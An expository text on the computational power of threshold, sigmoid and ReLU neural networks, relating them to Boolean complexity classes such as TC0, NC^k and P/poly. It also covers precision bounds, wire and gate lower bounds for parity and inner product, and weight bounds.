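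Kılıç's equality circuits have weights of constant size, whereas the best earlier circuits of comparable size had weights of order n. The weights fall from order n² to order n in circuits for comparing two numbers, finding the carry when adding two numbers, and deciding whether the first 1 in a string is at an odd position. Kılıç constructs the equality circuits explicitly, but for the other three functions uses a probabilistic argument that proves suitable weights exist without constructing them.

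## Which Boolean classes match networks of limited precision?

Rounding a threshold gate's weights finely enough leaves its output unchanged, so no error passes to the next layer. In sigmoid and ReLU networks, errors do pass between layers, and large weights can magnify them, so the precision a network needs depends on how fast errors can grow. At constant depth they grow slowly enough that O(log n) bits are sufficient, and the networks compute exactly the functions in TC0. Deeper networks match classes that contain TC0, up to P/poly.

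### How rounding errors grow

Suppose an activation function has outputs between 0 and 1 and is κ-Lipschitz, meaning that changing its argument by δ changes its output by at most κδ. For the sigmoid, κ is 1/4, its maximum slope, at 0. Suppose also that no weight exceeds W in absolute value. If a neuron's inputs change by amounts that add up to δ, the weighted sum changes by at most Wδ and the output by at most κWδ.

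In a network with s wires, each neuron has at most s inputs. If every neuron in one layer is off by at most e, the errors at the inputs of a neuron in the next layer add up to at most se, so that neuron is off by at most κsW·e. By induction, a network of depth d is (κsW)^d-Lipschitz whenever κsW is greater than 1. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* states this bound as a lemma.

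For a sigmoid network with 1,000 wires, weights up to 10 and three layers, κsW is 2,500, and 2,500³ is about 1.6 × 10^10. This is just under 2^34, so an error at the input can reduce the output's accuracy by at most 34 bits.

Bit inputs contain no error, so only rounding inside the network matters. If every neuron rounds its output with an error of at most η, the errors from the first layer pass through two more layers and those from the second layer pass through one, so the network's output is off by at most (2,500² + 2,500 + 1)η, or about 6.3 million times η. With a separation of 0.01 and the cut in the middle of the gap, the error must stay below 0.005, and thirty binary places per neuron are enough. Rounding the weights has a similar effect, because an error of η in every weight changes a weighted sum by at most sη when the neuron's inputs lie between 0 and 1. Actual errors will usually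 be far smaller, because the bound assumes that some neuron in every layer receives all 1,000 wires and that all the errors push in the same direction.

In general, a network with separation ε needs about d·log₂(κsW) + log₂(1/ε) bits. If s and W are polynomial in n and ε is at least 1/poly(n), this is O(log n) at constant depth, O(log² n) at depth log n, and polynomial in n at polynomial depth.

### Sigmoid networks and TC0

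The rounding bound is the main step in identifying the functions that sigmoid networks compute. In *A Comparison of the Computational Power of Sigmoid and Boolean Threshold Circuits*, Maass, Schnitger and Sontag proved that constant-depth sigmoid networks of polynomial size, with weights of polynomial magnitude and a separation of at least 1/poly(n), compute exactly the functions in TC0. For every constant d, such networks of depth d compute the same functions as majority circuits of depth d. The theorem also covers any other non-decreasing Lipschitz activation that approaches 0 on one side and 1 on the other at least as fast as 1/x^c, for some constant c > 0.

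Maass and colleagues turn a sigmoid network into a threshold circuit by replacing each hidden neuron with a step function built from threshold gates. For example, nine gates can use the same weights as the neuron, with gate k outputting 1 when the sigmoid would output at least k/10. The number of gates that output 1, divided by ten, is the neuron's output rounded down to one decimal place. If the weighted sum is 1, the sigmoid outputs 0.731, seven of the gates output 1, and the step function gives 0.7.

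A finer staircase takes more gates, but the rounding bound shows that steps of height 1/poly(n) are fine enough to preserve the answer. The next layer can add up the steps in its weighted sums, so the depth stays the same. The bound also lets us round the weights to O(log n) bits. The output neuron becomes a single threshold gate, since we only need to know which side of the cutoff its value falls on.

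This conversion uses many gates. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* derives a size of about (Ws)^d/ε from the proof, up to logarithmic factors, where s is now the size of the sigmoid network. For size 1,000, depth 3, weights up to 10 and separation 0.01, that is about 10^14 gates.

In the other direction, sigmoid networks can simulate threshold circuits with almost no overhead. A sigmoid neuron imitates a threshold gate if its weights are large enough to push its argument far from 0. If a circuit has integer weights and thresholds, lowering each threshold by 1/2 leaves every weighted sum at least 1/2 away from its threshold. Multiplying all weights and thresholds by a constant then widens this gap. For example, the constant can be 34 if each gate has at most 100 inputs with weights of at most 10.

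If every input to a neuron is within 0.00025 of the correct bit, the original weighted sum is off by at most 100 × 10 × 0.00025 = 0.25, which leaves it at least 0.25 from the threshold. The sigmoid's argument is then at least 34 × 0.25 = 8.5 in absolute value, so its output is within e^(−8.5) ≈ 0.0002 of the correct bit. This is below 0.00025, so the errors stay within that bound however many layers there are. The multiplier, 34 here, only has to grow logarithmically with the size and weights of the circuit.

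Converting a network into a threshold circuit and back also widens its gap. The final network outputs at least 3/4 on one side and at most 1/4 on the other, even if the original gap was only 1/poly(n). Requiring a constant gap therefore doesn't shrink the class.

Exponential lower bounds for majority circuits carry over to these sigmoid networks. For example, polynomial-size MAJ of MAJ circuits cannot compute the inner product function, so polynomial-size sigmoid networks of depth two with polynomial weights and a separation of at least 1/poly(n) cannot compute it either. Polynomial lower bounds with a specific exponent, such as n^1.5 gates, do not carry over in this way, because the conversion to threshold gates can increase the size by a larger power of n.

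Even with weights as large as 2^poly(n), polynomial-size sigmoid networks of constant depth can still be no more powerful than TC0, though Maass and colleagues note that the threshold circuit then needs a constant factor more layers. With no limit on the weights or the separation, the theorem fails for some activation functions. Maass recalls that Sontag constructed a smooth, increasing function with which a two-neuron network can compute any Boolean function, given large enough weights. This function can meet all the theorem's conditions on activations.

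A smooth curve could do this if it rose almost in a straight line along each of infinitely many stretches, with tiny bumps whose pattern along each stretch encodes one truth table. The first neuron converts the input bits to a binary number and uses its bias to select a stretch. The second neuron subtracts the straight line and magnifies the bump that remains. There are 2^(2^n) truth tables on n bits, so the bias has to be enormous, and the position it selects encodes the function.

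### Arbitrary real weights

Sontag's function is artificial, and Maass showed that ordinary piecewise-linear activation functions, such as ReLU, do not gain similar power from unlimited weights. Constant-depth networks of polynomial size with these activations compute only functions in TC0, even with arbitrary real weights and no separation.

Muroga's bound for threshold gates came from a system of linear inequalities in the weights, and with ReLU neurons the inequalities are no longer linear. If one neuron outputs α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ and the next multiplies this by β, the products βα₁ and βα₂ appear. Maass removes such products by moving weights towards the input. For ReLU,

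3·ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) = ReLU(6x₁ − 3x₂),

so a weight of 3 between two neurons can become 1 if the weights leading into the first neuron triple. A weight of −3 becomes −1 in the same way. In the end every connection between neurons has weight −1, 0 or 1, and the only unknowns are the biases, the weights on the input variables and the final cut.

For each of the 2^n inputs, we can now write down which linear piece every neuron uses and which side of the cut the output falls on. These conditions are linear inequalities in the unknowns, so a solution with short rational numbers exists. If the activation bends at points other than 0, we must also scale those points, which adds one unknown per neuron but keeps the inequalities linear.

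A neuron that feeds two others through different weights can't absorb both of them, so Maass first duplicates neurons until each one feeds only one other. At depth d this turns s neurons into at most 1.5·s^(d−1), which is polynomial only if the depth is constant. In the resulting network with w parameters, every weight is a fraction whose numerator and denominator are at most

(2w + 1)! · 2^(2a(2w+1)),

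where a is the number of bits allowed before and after the binary point in the inputs and in the description of the activation. For a ReLU network with a thousand parameters after the duplication, this allows about 23,000 bits each for the numerator and denominator. Constant-depth threshold circuits can add, multiply and divide numbers of polynomial length, so they can reproduce the network's arithmetic exactly.

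Maass also extended the result to piecewise-polynomial activations, provided the degree is constant and the number of pieces is at most polynomial in n. Moving weights towards the input no longer makes the problem linear, because a neuron that squares α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ outputs α₁²x₁² + 2α₁α₂x₁x₂ + α₂²x₂², which is quadratic in the weights.

Maass treats each product of weights as a separate unknown. The inequalities then become linear again and have a short rational solution, but the value it assigns to "α₁α₂" may differ from the product of the values it assigns to α₁ and α₂. Such a solution doesn't give usable weights for the original network, but it can still be used to compute the same function. The inequalities force every comparison to come out as it did in the original network, so a threshold circuit can track which terms appear in each neuron's output and add up their assigned values. The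 theorem therefore puts these functions in TC0, but it doesn't show that the networks themselves can compute them with short weights.

The sigmoid is not piecewise polynomial. Maass's theorem applies to piecewise polynomial approximations of the sigmoid of any fixed degree, but it is unclear whether exact sigmoid networks with unlimited weights and no separation are even in P/poly.

### More layers, fewer inputs per neuron

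The classes NC^k and AC^k allow depth to grow as a power of log n, and networks with a similar depth lie between them if their neurons have few inputs. Shawe-Taylor, Anthony and Kern (1992), in *Classes of Feedforward Neural Networks and Their Circuit Complexity*, defined a class NN^k for such networks. It contains the functions that polynomial-size networks can compute with any non-decreasing activations with values between 0 and 1, at most Δ inputs per neuron, b bits for each weight and each neuron's output, and depth h, where

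- log Δ = O(√(log n)),
- b · log Δ = O(log n),
- h · log Δ = O(log^k n).

The number of inputs per neuron (the fan-in) can grow faster than any power of log n, but slower than any fixed positive power of n. The more inputs each neuron has, the fewer bits of precision it can use. If n is 65,536 and we set all the hidden constants to 1, neurons can have 16 inputs and 4 bits of precision, or 2 inputs and 16 bits. For k = 2, the depth can be 64 in the first case and 256 in the second.

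Shawe-Taylor and colleagues proved that NC^k ⊆ NN^k ⊆ AC^k for every k. The first inclusion needs only one bit of precision. A neuron with two inputs of weight 1 computes AND if its threshold is 1.5, and OR if its threshold is 0.5.

The proof of the second inclusion starts by removing negative weights. Each neuron v, with activation f, gets a partner whose weights are the negatives of v's weights and whose activation is 1 − f(−z). If v outputs y, its partner outputs 1 − y. Since −wy = w(1 − y) − w, a connection from v with weight −w can be replaced by a connection from its partner with weight w. Shifting the next neuron's activation accounts for the constant −w. This at most doubles the number of neurons.

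Next, threshold gates replace the neurons. With b bits, a neuron has at most 2^b possible outputs t₁ < t₂ < …, so 2^b threshold gates can represent it. Gate i outputs 1 if the neuron's output would be at least tᵢ. With two bits and the values 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, an output of 1/2 turns on the first three gates. The next layer recovers the number by giving each gate after the first a weight of 1/4, the difference between neighbouring values. This is the same staircase as in the sigmoid proof, but it is exact here because the neuron's output is already rounded.

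The last step turns each threshold gate into AND and OR gates, using a connection between circuits and communication that Karchmer and Wigderson discovered in 1988. Suppose Alice has an input on which the gate outputs 0, Bob has one on which it outputs 1, and they want to find a position where Alice has a 0 and Bob has a 1. If they can always do this by exchanging t bits, then some depth-t circuit of two-input AND and OR gates computes the gate's function. Each bit from Alice becomes an AND gate. Her bit divides the inputs with output 0 into two groups, and the function is the AND of two functions that each give 0 on one of the groups and 1 wherever the original function is 1. Each bit from Bob becomes an OR gate by the same argument with 0 and 1 exchanged.

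For a threshold gate with positive weights, Alice and Bob can search by repeatedly halving the set of inputs. Alice's total is smaller than Bob's, so it must be smaller on at least one half. Alice sends her total for the first half, and Bob replies with one bit to indicate whether his is larger. If it is, they continue with that half. Otherwise, they continue with the other half.

In an example with weights 3, 2, 2, 1 and threshold 5, Alice has 1001, with weighted total 4, and Bob has 0111, with weighted total 5. On the first two inputs Alice's total is 3 and Bob's is 2, so they move to the last two, where Alice's total is 1 and Bob's is 3. On the third input Alice has 0 and Bob has 2, so they have found a position they were looking for.

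With Δ inputs, the search takes log₂ Δ rounds. Alice sends about b + log₂ Δ bits in each round. These bits correspond to consecutive layers of AND gates, which a single layer of wide AND gates can replace, so each round adds only two layers to the circuit.

The threshold copies from the previous step would lengthen the search, since a neuron that had Δ inputs now has up to 2^b · Δ. Shawe-Taylor and colleagues avoid this by keeping all the copies of one neuron together. The copies always turn on in order, so when only one group is left, Alice sends the number of its highest copy that is on for her. The next copy is off for her and on for Bob.

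The whole circuit has depth h(2 log₂ Δ + 1), which is O(log^k n). The logarithm of its size is at most log n + b·log Δ + (log Δ)², up to constant factors. The limits on Δ and b in the definition of NN^k keep this logarithm at O(log n), so the size is polynomial.

For threshold gates, the limit on precision is unnecessary if the fan-in Δ is even smaller. By Muroga's bound, such gates need only short weights. Shawe-Taylor and colleagues used this to show that networks of threshold gates with arbitrary weights also lie between NC^k and AC^k if Δ is O((log n)^(1−c)) for some constant c between 0 and 1. They left open whether a limit on fan-in also makes precision irrelevant for other activations. In their view, large fan-in adds much more computational power than the details of the activation function.

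Removing the limit on fan-in gives the class TC^k, the functions computed by polynomial-size threshold circuits of depth O(log^k n). It lies between AC^k and NC^(k+1), for the same reasons that TC^0 lies between AC^0 and NC^1.

### Polynomial depth and P/poly

If depth can grow polynomially with n, polynomial-size ReLU networks with polynomially many bits per weight compute exactly the functions in P/poly.

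They can compute everything in P/poly because a ReLU neuron can act as a NOR gate. For bits x and y, ReLU(1 − x − y) is 1 if both are 0, and 0 otherwise. Any polynomial-size Boolean circuit can be rebuilt from NOR gates with a constant factor more gates, so a polynomial-size ReLU network whose weights are all −1 and whose biases are all 1 can compute the same function.

The converse depends on how quickly the bit length of the activations grows. In a ReLU network with integer weights, it grows only in proportion to depth, and the same is true with fractional weights. All the weights and biases have a common denominator D with polynomially many bits, so every neuron in layer l outputs an integer divided by D^l. The numerators and denominators therefore still have polynomial length after polynomially many layers.

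An ordinary algorithm can therefore evaluate the network in polynomial time. Giving the algorithm the weights for each input length as advice yields circuits of polynomial size. In *Why ReLU?*, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) prove that evaluation takes polynomial time for all piecewise-linear activations with rational slopes and breakpoints.

So at polynomial depth, increasing the precision from one bit per weight to polynomially many reduces network size by at most a polynomial factor. By the same argument, ReLU networks of depth O(log^k n) with polynomially many bits per weight compute only functions in TC^k, because constant-depth threshold circuits can carry out the arithmetic of one ReLU layer on numbers of polynomial length. Replacing each threshold gate with a pair of ReLU neurons gives the reverse inclusion.

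### Activations that multiply

The argument fails for polynomial activations. Each ReLU layer adds bits to the numbers in the network, but a neuron that squares its input doubles the input's length in bits. Starting from 2 and squaring forty times gives 2^(2^40), which takes over a trillion bits to write out.

That particular number is easy to describe, since it is a 1 followed by zeros in binary. The difficulty comes from mixing squares with sums. Squaring neurons can multiply any two numbers, because

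xy = ½[(x + y)² − x² − y²].

Doron-Arad and Mossel show that every non-linear polynomial f with rational coefficients can do the same. If f has degree m, then xy is a weighted sum of f(x + y + j), f(x + j) and f(y + j) for j = 0, 1, …, m, with rational weights. A network that combines neurons that apply f with purely additive ones can therefore carry out any sequence of additions, subtractions and multiplications.

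Allender and colleagues showed in 2009 that finding a chosen binary digit of the result of such a sequence is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP. Doron-Arad and Mossel prove that this remains true when every intermediate value lies between −1 and 1, so the difficulty comes from the number of digits rather than the size of the values.

They use this to compare training problems in a "bit model", which counts operations on binary digits rather than treating real numbers as single units. The problem is to decide whether there are weights of polynomial length that bring the loss on a dataset below a target. For deep networks, this is NP-complete with piecewise-linear activations and #P-hard with non-linear polynomial ones. The #P-hardness proof relies on an unusual loss function that depends on a single digit of the output.

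A network that computes a Boolean function only needs its output to be on the correct side of 1/2, which is easier than producing a chosen digit. The corresponding problem is to decide whether a sequence of additions, subtractions and multiplications ends in a positive number. Bürgisser and Jindal showed in 2024 that a fast randomised algorithm for this problem would give one for every problem in NP, if a conjecture about the factors of polynomials is true.

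A network can take the description of the sequence as part of its input, so a single family of polynomial-size networks with squaring neurons can solve this problem for all sequences. Placing all such families in P/poly would therefore require polynomial-size circuits for the problem, which counting bits, as in the ReLU argument, does not provide.

Polynomial activations cause this problem only when the depth grows faster than log n. Maass's theorem covers them at constant depth. At depth c·log₂ n, repeated squaring multiplies the length of a number by n^c, which is still polynomial. Rounding also removes the problem at any polynomial depth. Doron-Arad and Mossel note that evaluation takes polynomial time if every neuron rounds its output to polynomially many bits and its activation is computable in polynomial time. A sigmoid or squaring network run on a computer with fixed-length numbers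 is therefore in P/poly, even if the exact network it approximates is not.

### Depth against precision

The table lists the classes for networks of polynomial size. An equals sign means that the networks compute exactly the functions in the class, and ⊆ means that only containment is known. The entries for sigmoid networks assume a separation of at least 1/poly(n). "Small fan-in" means the limits in NN^k in the first column, and O((log n)^(1−c)) inputs per gate in the other two. Except in the rows with small fan-in, the class changes with depth but hardly with precision, because these classes ignore polynomial differences in size.

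| Depth | O(log n) bits per weight | Polynomially many bits per weight | Arbitrary real weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | = TC0 (threshold, ReLU, sigmoid) | = TC0 (threshold, ReLU, sigmoid) | = TC0 (threshold, ReLU); ⊆ TC0 (any piecewise polynomial of constant degree) |
| O(log^k n), small fan-in | NC^k ⊆ NN^k ⊆ AC^k | between NC^k and AC^k (threshold) | between NC^k and AC^k (threshold) |
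| O(log^k n), any fan-in | = TC^k (threshold, ReLU) | = TC^k (threshold, ReLU) | = TC^k (threshold) |
| Polynomial | = P/poly (threshold, ReLU) | = P/poly (threshold, ReLU) | = P/poly (threshold) |

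## Do smooth neurons compute more than threshold neurons?

Constant-depth sigmoid networks compute the same functions as majority circuits of the same depth if their weights are polynomial and their separation is at least 1/poly(n). Goldmann and colleagues took this to mean that real-valued neurons add little computational power. But the equivalence ignores polynomial factors in size, so sigmoid neurons can still save many connections. Without the separation condition, a small depth-two network can compute functions that need exponential size in majority circuits of that depth, although it does this by storing very long numbers in its biases.

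*New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks*, from November 2026, distinguishes three kinds of sigmoid network:

| Name | Weights | Separation | Threshold counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | at most polynomial | at least 1/poly(n) | majority circuits |
| Small-weight | at most polynomial | none required | majority circuits |
| Unrestricted | any real numbers | none required | threshold circuits |

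Maass and colleagues found networks without separation less interesting, because an arbitrarily small change in one neuron's output can flip the answer. But complexity theorists routinely study threshold gates whose weighted sums come exponentially close to the threshold, which is an argument for studying these networks too.

### Computing squares with a curve

A threshold gate ignores everything about its weighted sum except which side of the threshold it falls on. A sigmoid neuron also responds to the size of the sum, and because the sigmoid is curved, a network can use it to compute squares. For small z,

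σ(s + z) + σ(s − z) ≈ 2σ(s) + σ″(s)z²,

where σ is the sigmoid and σ″ is its second derivative. Any fixed s works except 0, where the sigmoid has no curvature and the two terms always add up to 1.

Maass and colleagues used this to decide whether exactly one of two n-bit strings has a majority of ones. Let a be positive if at least half the bits of the first string are ones, and negative otherwise, and define b the same way for the second string. Then a and b have opposite signs exactly when (a − b)² exceeds (a + b)². Two neurons compute each square, so five neurons are enough at depth two, including the output neuron. No constant number of threshold gates can compute this function at depth two, whatever their weights.

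At depth three, a constant number of threshold gates is enough. DasGupta and Schnitger, in *Analog versus Discrete Neural Networks*, found a function for which extra layers do not close the gap. It compares X², where X is the number of ones in an n-bit string, with Y, the number of ones in an n²-bit string. One neuron computes

σ(a + X/L) ≈ σ(a) + σ′(a)X/L + σ″(a)X²/(2L²)

for a large number L. The output neuron also reads the input bits directly, so it can subtract the first two terms, scale the third up to X², and compare the result with Y. If L is of order n³, the error is at most 1/4, which is too small to affect a comparison of two integers. Two neurons therefore compute the function, whereas a threshold circuit of any depth needs at least on the order of log n gates. That is close to the true number, because log n · log log n · log log log n gates are enough, up to a constant factor.

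### Parity with 3n wires

The savings in wires can be much larger. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Saks proved that threshold circuits of depth d need n^(1+ε) wires to compute parity, where ε is positive but shrinks exponentially as d grows. According to *Quantified Derandomization of Linear Threshold Circuits* (2017), this bound is essentially tight, because earlier constructions use a number of wires of the same form. In *Average-Case Lower Bounds and Satisfiability Algorithms for Small Threshold Circuits* (2018), Chen, Santhanam and Srinivasan strengthened the bound by showing that circuits with too few wires barely do better than guessing on random inputs.

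A robust sigmoid network of depth three needs only 3n wires. Let s be the number of ones in the input. The construction in *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* has the following layers:

1. One neuron reads all n inputs and outputs g = σ(s/n).
2. Each of n neurons reads only g. Neuron k outputs almost 1 if s ≥ k, and almost 0 otherwise.
3. The output neuron adds up these n values with weights that alternate in sign, as in the four-bit parity network, and checks whether the total is closer to 1 or to 0.

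The second layer works because the possible values of g are at least 1/(6n) apart. Neuron k subtracts σ((k − ½)/n), which lies between the values of g for s = k − 1 and s = k, from g and multiplies the difference by about 12n·ln(10n). The sigmoid's argument is then far enough from 0 that its output is within 1/(10n) of the correct bit, so the n errors add up to at most 1/10.

For four bits, the multiplier is 178. If two inputs are ones, g is about 0.622 and the second layer outputs roughly 1.000, 0.995, 0.006 and 0.000. Their alternating sum is 0.011, close to the correct value of 0. For a hundred bits, the network has 300 wires, compared with 10,100 in the depth-two majority circuit. With different output weights, the same design can compute any symmetric function, one that depends only on the number of ones in the input.

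The difference comes from the first neuron, whose output has n + 1 possible values and so carries about log₂ n bits, whereas a threshold gate outputs a single bit. A ReLU neuron can output s exactly, so the sigmoid's curvature isn't needed. If the other neurons in the ReLU parity network each read s from this neuron through one wire, that network also needs only about 3n wires.

The sigmoid construction came out of an attempt to prove that sigmoid networks need superlinearly many wires to compute parity. The researchers had a flawed sketch of a proof and asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to formalise it. The model instead found the construction, which refutes the claim.

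Computing parity takes fewer wires with smooth neurons than with threshold neurons, but almost as many neurons. With polynomial weights, a network of depth d needs about n^(1/(d−1)) neurons to compute the parity of n bits, whether it uses sigmoids or majority gates. Siu, Roychowdhury and Kailath proved this lower bound in the 1990s by approximating the neurons with rational functions (ratios of polynomials).

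### Why depth two needs almost n² wires

The same technique shows that the saving in wires disappears at depth two. Robust sigmoid networks of that depth can compute parity with O(n²) wires and need at least on the order of n²/log² n. The proof extends Paturi and Saks's argument for majority circuits.

Suppose a depth-two network has E wires, and choose a number d. A hidden neuron with at most d wires depends on at most d input bits, so a polynomial of degree d reproduces it exactly. At most E/d neurons have more than d wires, and a rational function of degree O(log² n) approximates each of them closely enough. (The degree of a rational function is the larger of the degrees of its numerator and denominator.) Adding these functions gives a rational function of degree about d + (E/d)·log² n. This degree is smallest when d is about √E · log n, and it is then of the same order as d.

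This function must be positive where the parity is 1 and negative where it is 0. If P/Q has the right signs, so does the polynomial P·Q. Averaging P·Q over all orderings of the inputs gives a polynomial in s that changes sign n times as s goes from 0 to n, so its degree is at least n. The degree of P/Q is then at least n/2, so √E · log n is at least of order n, which gives the bound on E.

The argument fails at depth three because a neuron with a single wire can depend on all n inputs through the neuron below it, as happens in the second layer of the 3n-wire network.

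### Why random restrictions leave polynomials

Some functions are harder than parity for robust networks of depth three. One explicit function, computable in polynomial time, requires at least n^1.5 neurons and n^2.5 wires, up to logarithmic factors. Kane and Williams, in *Super-Linear Gate and Super-Quadratic Wire Lower Bounds* (2015), had proved the same bounds for threshold circuits with a majority gate on top. Their theorem doesn't carry over to sigmoid networks, because converting them to threshold gates can increase their size too much.

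The function takes two n-bit strings, x and y. It splits y into m blocks, where m is of order log n · log log n, and computes the parity of each block. It then uses x to select a function of m bits from a list of 2^n functions, and applies it to the parities. Any two functions on the list agree on only about half of their inputs, so any collection of 2^(n/2) functions lacks even a slightly useful approximation to some function on the list.

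The proof for threshold circuits fixes the bits of y at random, except for one randomly chosen bit in each block. The parity of each block then equals its free bit or that bit's opposite, so the circuit still has to compute the selected function of m bits. But most gates in the first layer become constant, because the fixed bits usually push the weighted sum too far from the threshold for the free bits to matter. On average, only a fraction of about m/√n of the gates still depend on the free bits.

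If the number of gates in the original circuit was below n^1.5 by a large enough logarithmic factor, so few gates survive that fewer than n/2 bits can describe any second-layer gate and everything below it. Some function on the list is therefore almost uncorrelated with every gate that can be described this way. A top gate with polynomial weights can compute a function only if at least one of its inputs is noticeably correlated with that function, so the circuit cannot compute this one.

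Sigmoid neurons don't become constant in this way. The output of the neuron σ((x₁ + … + xₙ)/n²) still changes by about 1/(4n²) when a free bit flips, no matter how we fix the other bits. Later layers can magnify this change by any polynomial factor, so we can't ignore it in the proof.

Fixing most of the bits usually confines the neuron's weighted sum to a short interval or pushes it so far from 0 that the output barely changes. On a short interval, a Taylor polynomial approximates the sigmoid very closely. For example, if the weighted sum stays within 0.1 of 1, replacing the neuron with the constant σ(1) ≈ 0.731 causes an error of up to 0.02, but a quadratic polynomial reduces this to about 0.000006. The proof uses intervals of length 1/polylog(n) and polynomials of degree about log n / log log n, which makes the error smaller than any chosen 1/poly(n).

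Most first-layer neurons now have their own polynomial, and the argument would fail if we counted them separately. But each second-layer neuron adds up its inputs, and a weighted sum of polynomials of degree k is a single polynomial of degree at most k. With only m free bits, this polynomial has fewer than n^c coefficients for any constant c > 0 once n is large, however many neurons it replaces. Rational functions would not work, because adding them increases their degree.

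Random restrictions also show that a robust network of depth d with noticeably fewer than n^(1/(2(d−1))) neurons agrees with parity on barely more than half of all inputs. This matches what Chen and colleagues proved for threshold circuits. For robust networks of larger constant depth, nobody has proved a superlinear lower bound on wires for any explicit function. The 3n-wire construction shows that a function with such a bound can't be symmetric.

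### Small weights without separation

Without the separation requirement, depth-two networks with small weights can compute more functions. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* proves that depth-two networks of polynomial size compute exactly the functions in THR of MAJ when their weights are integers of polynomial size and their biases are real numbers between −1 and 1.

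Such a network is easy to turn into a THR of MAJ circuit. Without the bias, each hidden neuron's weighted sum is an integer with only polynomially many possible values. A weighted sum of exact threshold gates, each a difference of two majority gates, therefore reproduces the neuron's output exactly. The output neuron becomes a threshold gate, which can have large weights.

In the other direction, the network has to imitate a top gate with exponentially large weights while its own top weights are only 1 and −1. It stores the large weights in the biases of the hidden neurons. For small δ,

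σ(u + β + δα) − σ(u + β) ≈ δα · σ′(u + β).

So two neurons whose biases differ by δα act like a single neuron with activation σ′ and top weight δα. If the weights α are 1, 2, 4, …, 2^(n−1), we can keep all the biases in range by making δ smaller than 2^(−n). This scales every contribution to the top gate by δ, which makes the gap tiny but leaves the sign of the total unchanged.

It remains to build the sharp step of a majority gate from σ′. Since u takes only finitely many values, say t, any function of u can be written as a weighted sum of t functions σ′(u + β), with suitable choices of β. Adjusting the biases slightly can also make the approximation above exact. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proved the equivalence after the researchers noticed that all its examples of functions beyond MAJ of MAJ were in THR of MAJ.

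Small-weight sigmoid networks can be exponentially smaller than MAJ of MAJ circuits, even though both use integer weights of polynomial size, because some functions in THR of MAJ need MAJ of MAJ circuits of exponential size. If we require a separation of 1/poly(n), the sigmoid networks can be smaller by at most a polynomial factor.

This comparison favors the sigmoid networks because it limits the magnitude of their biases but not the number of digits. Biases that differ by 2^(−n) need about n binary places, and a threshold gate could store the same information in n-bit integer weights. The sigmoid networks have an exponential advantage only because the majority circuits aren't allowed numbers that long.

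By a similar construction, depth-two sigmoid networks of polynomial size can compute everything in THR of THR with top weights of 1 and −1, although the hidden neurons may then need large weights.

### Unrestricted weights

It is hard to prove anything about sigmoid networks with arbitrary real weights and no separation. Muroga's gate-by-gate bound on the weights does not apply, because sigmoid neurons pass on real numbers, but at depth two we can bound all the weights together. If a depth-two network has n inputs and s neurons, the same wiring can compute the same function with weights and biases of magnitude at most 2^(O(sn log(sn))).

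The proof replaces each weight wⱼ with Wⱼ = e^(−wⱼ) and each bias b with B = e^(−b), so that a hidden neuron outputs

1 / (1 + B · W₁^x₁ · … · Wₙ^xₙ).

Each xⱼ is 0 or 1, so the denominator is a polynomial in the new unknowns. Multiplying out the denominators turns the condition for each of the 2^n inputs into a polynomial inequality. A theorem by Basu, Pollack and Roy guarantees a solution in fractions whose length depends on the number of unknowns and the degree, but not on the number of inequalities. Taking logarithms recovers the weights. The result bounds their magnitude but not how many digits they need after the binary point.

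At depth three, the exponents would include outputs of other sigmoid neurons instead of bits, so the conditions would no longer be polynomial. No weight bound is known for this depth. Nobody knows whether polynomial-size networks with unrestricted weights compute only functions in P/poly, but nobody has shown that they are much more powerful than threshold circuits.

Lower bounds are scarce as well. Communication arguments, which work well for threshold gates, fail because a sigmoid neuron can have a different output on each of the 2^n inputs, so communicating its output may take n bits. *VC Dimension in Circuit Complexity* (Koiran, 1995) proved the first lower bound for this model. The bound is for the selection function, which takes n data bits and an address of log₂ n bits, and outputs the data bit at that address.

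Suppose a network with m neurons computes this function. If we fix the data bits, we get a network that reads only the address, and the data bits only shift its biases. By choosing the data bits, we can make it compute any of the 2^n functions of the address, so varying at most m biases produces every possible labelling of n inputs. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs for which this is possible, so the network's VC dimension is at least n.

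For threshold gates, the VC dimension is at most about m log m, so m must be at least of order n/log n. For sigmoid neurons, the best general upper bound is of order m⁴, which only implies that m is at least of order n^(1/4). Part of this gap reflects a real difference between the two kinds of neuron, since Koiran and Sontag (1995), in *Neural Networks with Quadratic VC Dimension*, showed that networks with continuous activations can have a VC dimension of at least the square of the number of weights.

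Sigmoid and ReLU networks of depth three can compute selection with O(√n) neurons. At depth two, the substitution with exponentials shows that a sigmoid network with m neurons has a VC dimension of at most 2m log₂(12m) when only the biases vary. Depth-two sigmoid networks therefore need at least on the order of n/log n neurons to compute selection, as threshold circuits do. For n = 2^20 data bits (about a million), they need at least 28,500 neurons, whereas n^(1/4) is 32.

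The saving at depth three depends on high precision. Musco (2017), in *VC-Dimension Bounds for Neural Circuits*, notes that if weights and biases have b bits, fixing the n data bits can give each neuron only about n · 2^b different biases. A network of m neurons can then compute at most (n · 2^b)^m functions of the address. Selection requires 2^n functions, one for each setting of the data bits, so m must be at least n/(b + log₂ n). With O(log n) bits per weight, selection takes on the order of n/log n neurons, whatever the activation function. A network with √n neurons needs weights with about √n bits.

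### Inner product with √(n log n) neurons

The inner product function (the parity of the number of positions where two n-bit strings both have a one) separates sigmoid networks from ReLU networks, although selection does not. *Quantified Derandomization of Linear Threshold Circuits* notes that threshold circuits of any depth need at least on the order of n gates to compute it. Vardi, Reichman, Pitassi and Shamir proved a lower bound of order n/log n for ReLU networks. Sigmoid networks with unrestricted weights need only O(√(n log n)) neurons, according to *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks*.

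The construction relies on multiplication. Four sigmoid neurons can multiply two numbers approximately, because

σ(t + hX + hY) − σ(t + hX) − σ(t + hY) + σ(t) ≈ σ″(t) · h² · XY,

and a smaller h makes the approximation more accurate. ReLU and threshold neurons can't do this, since they have no curvature.

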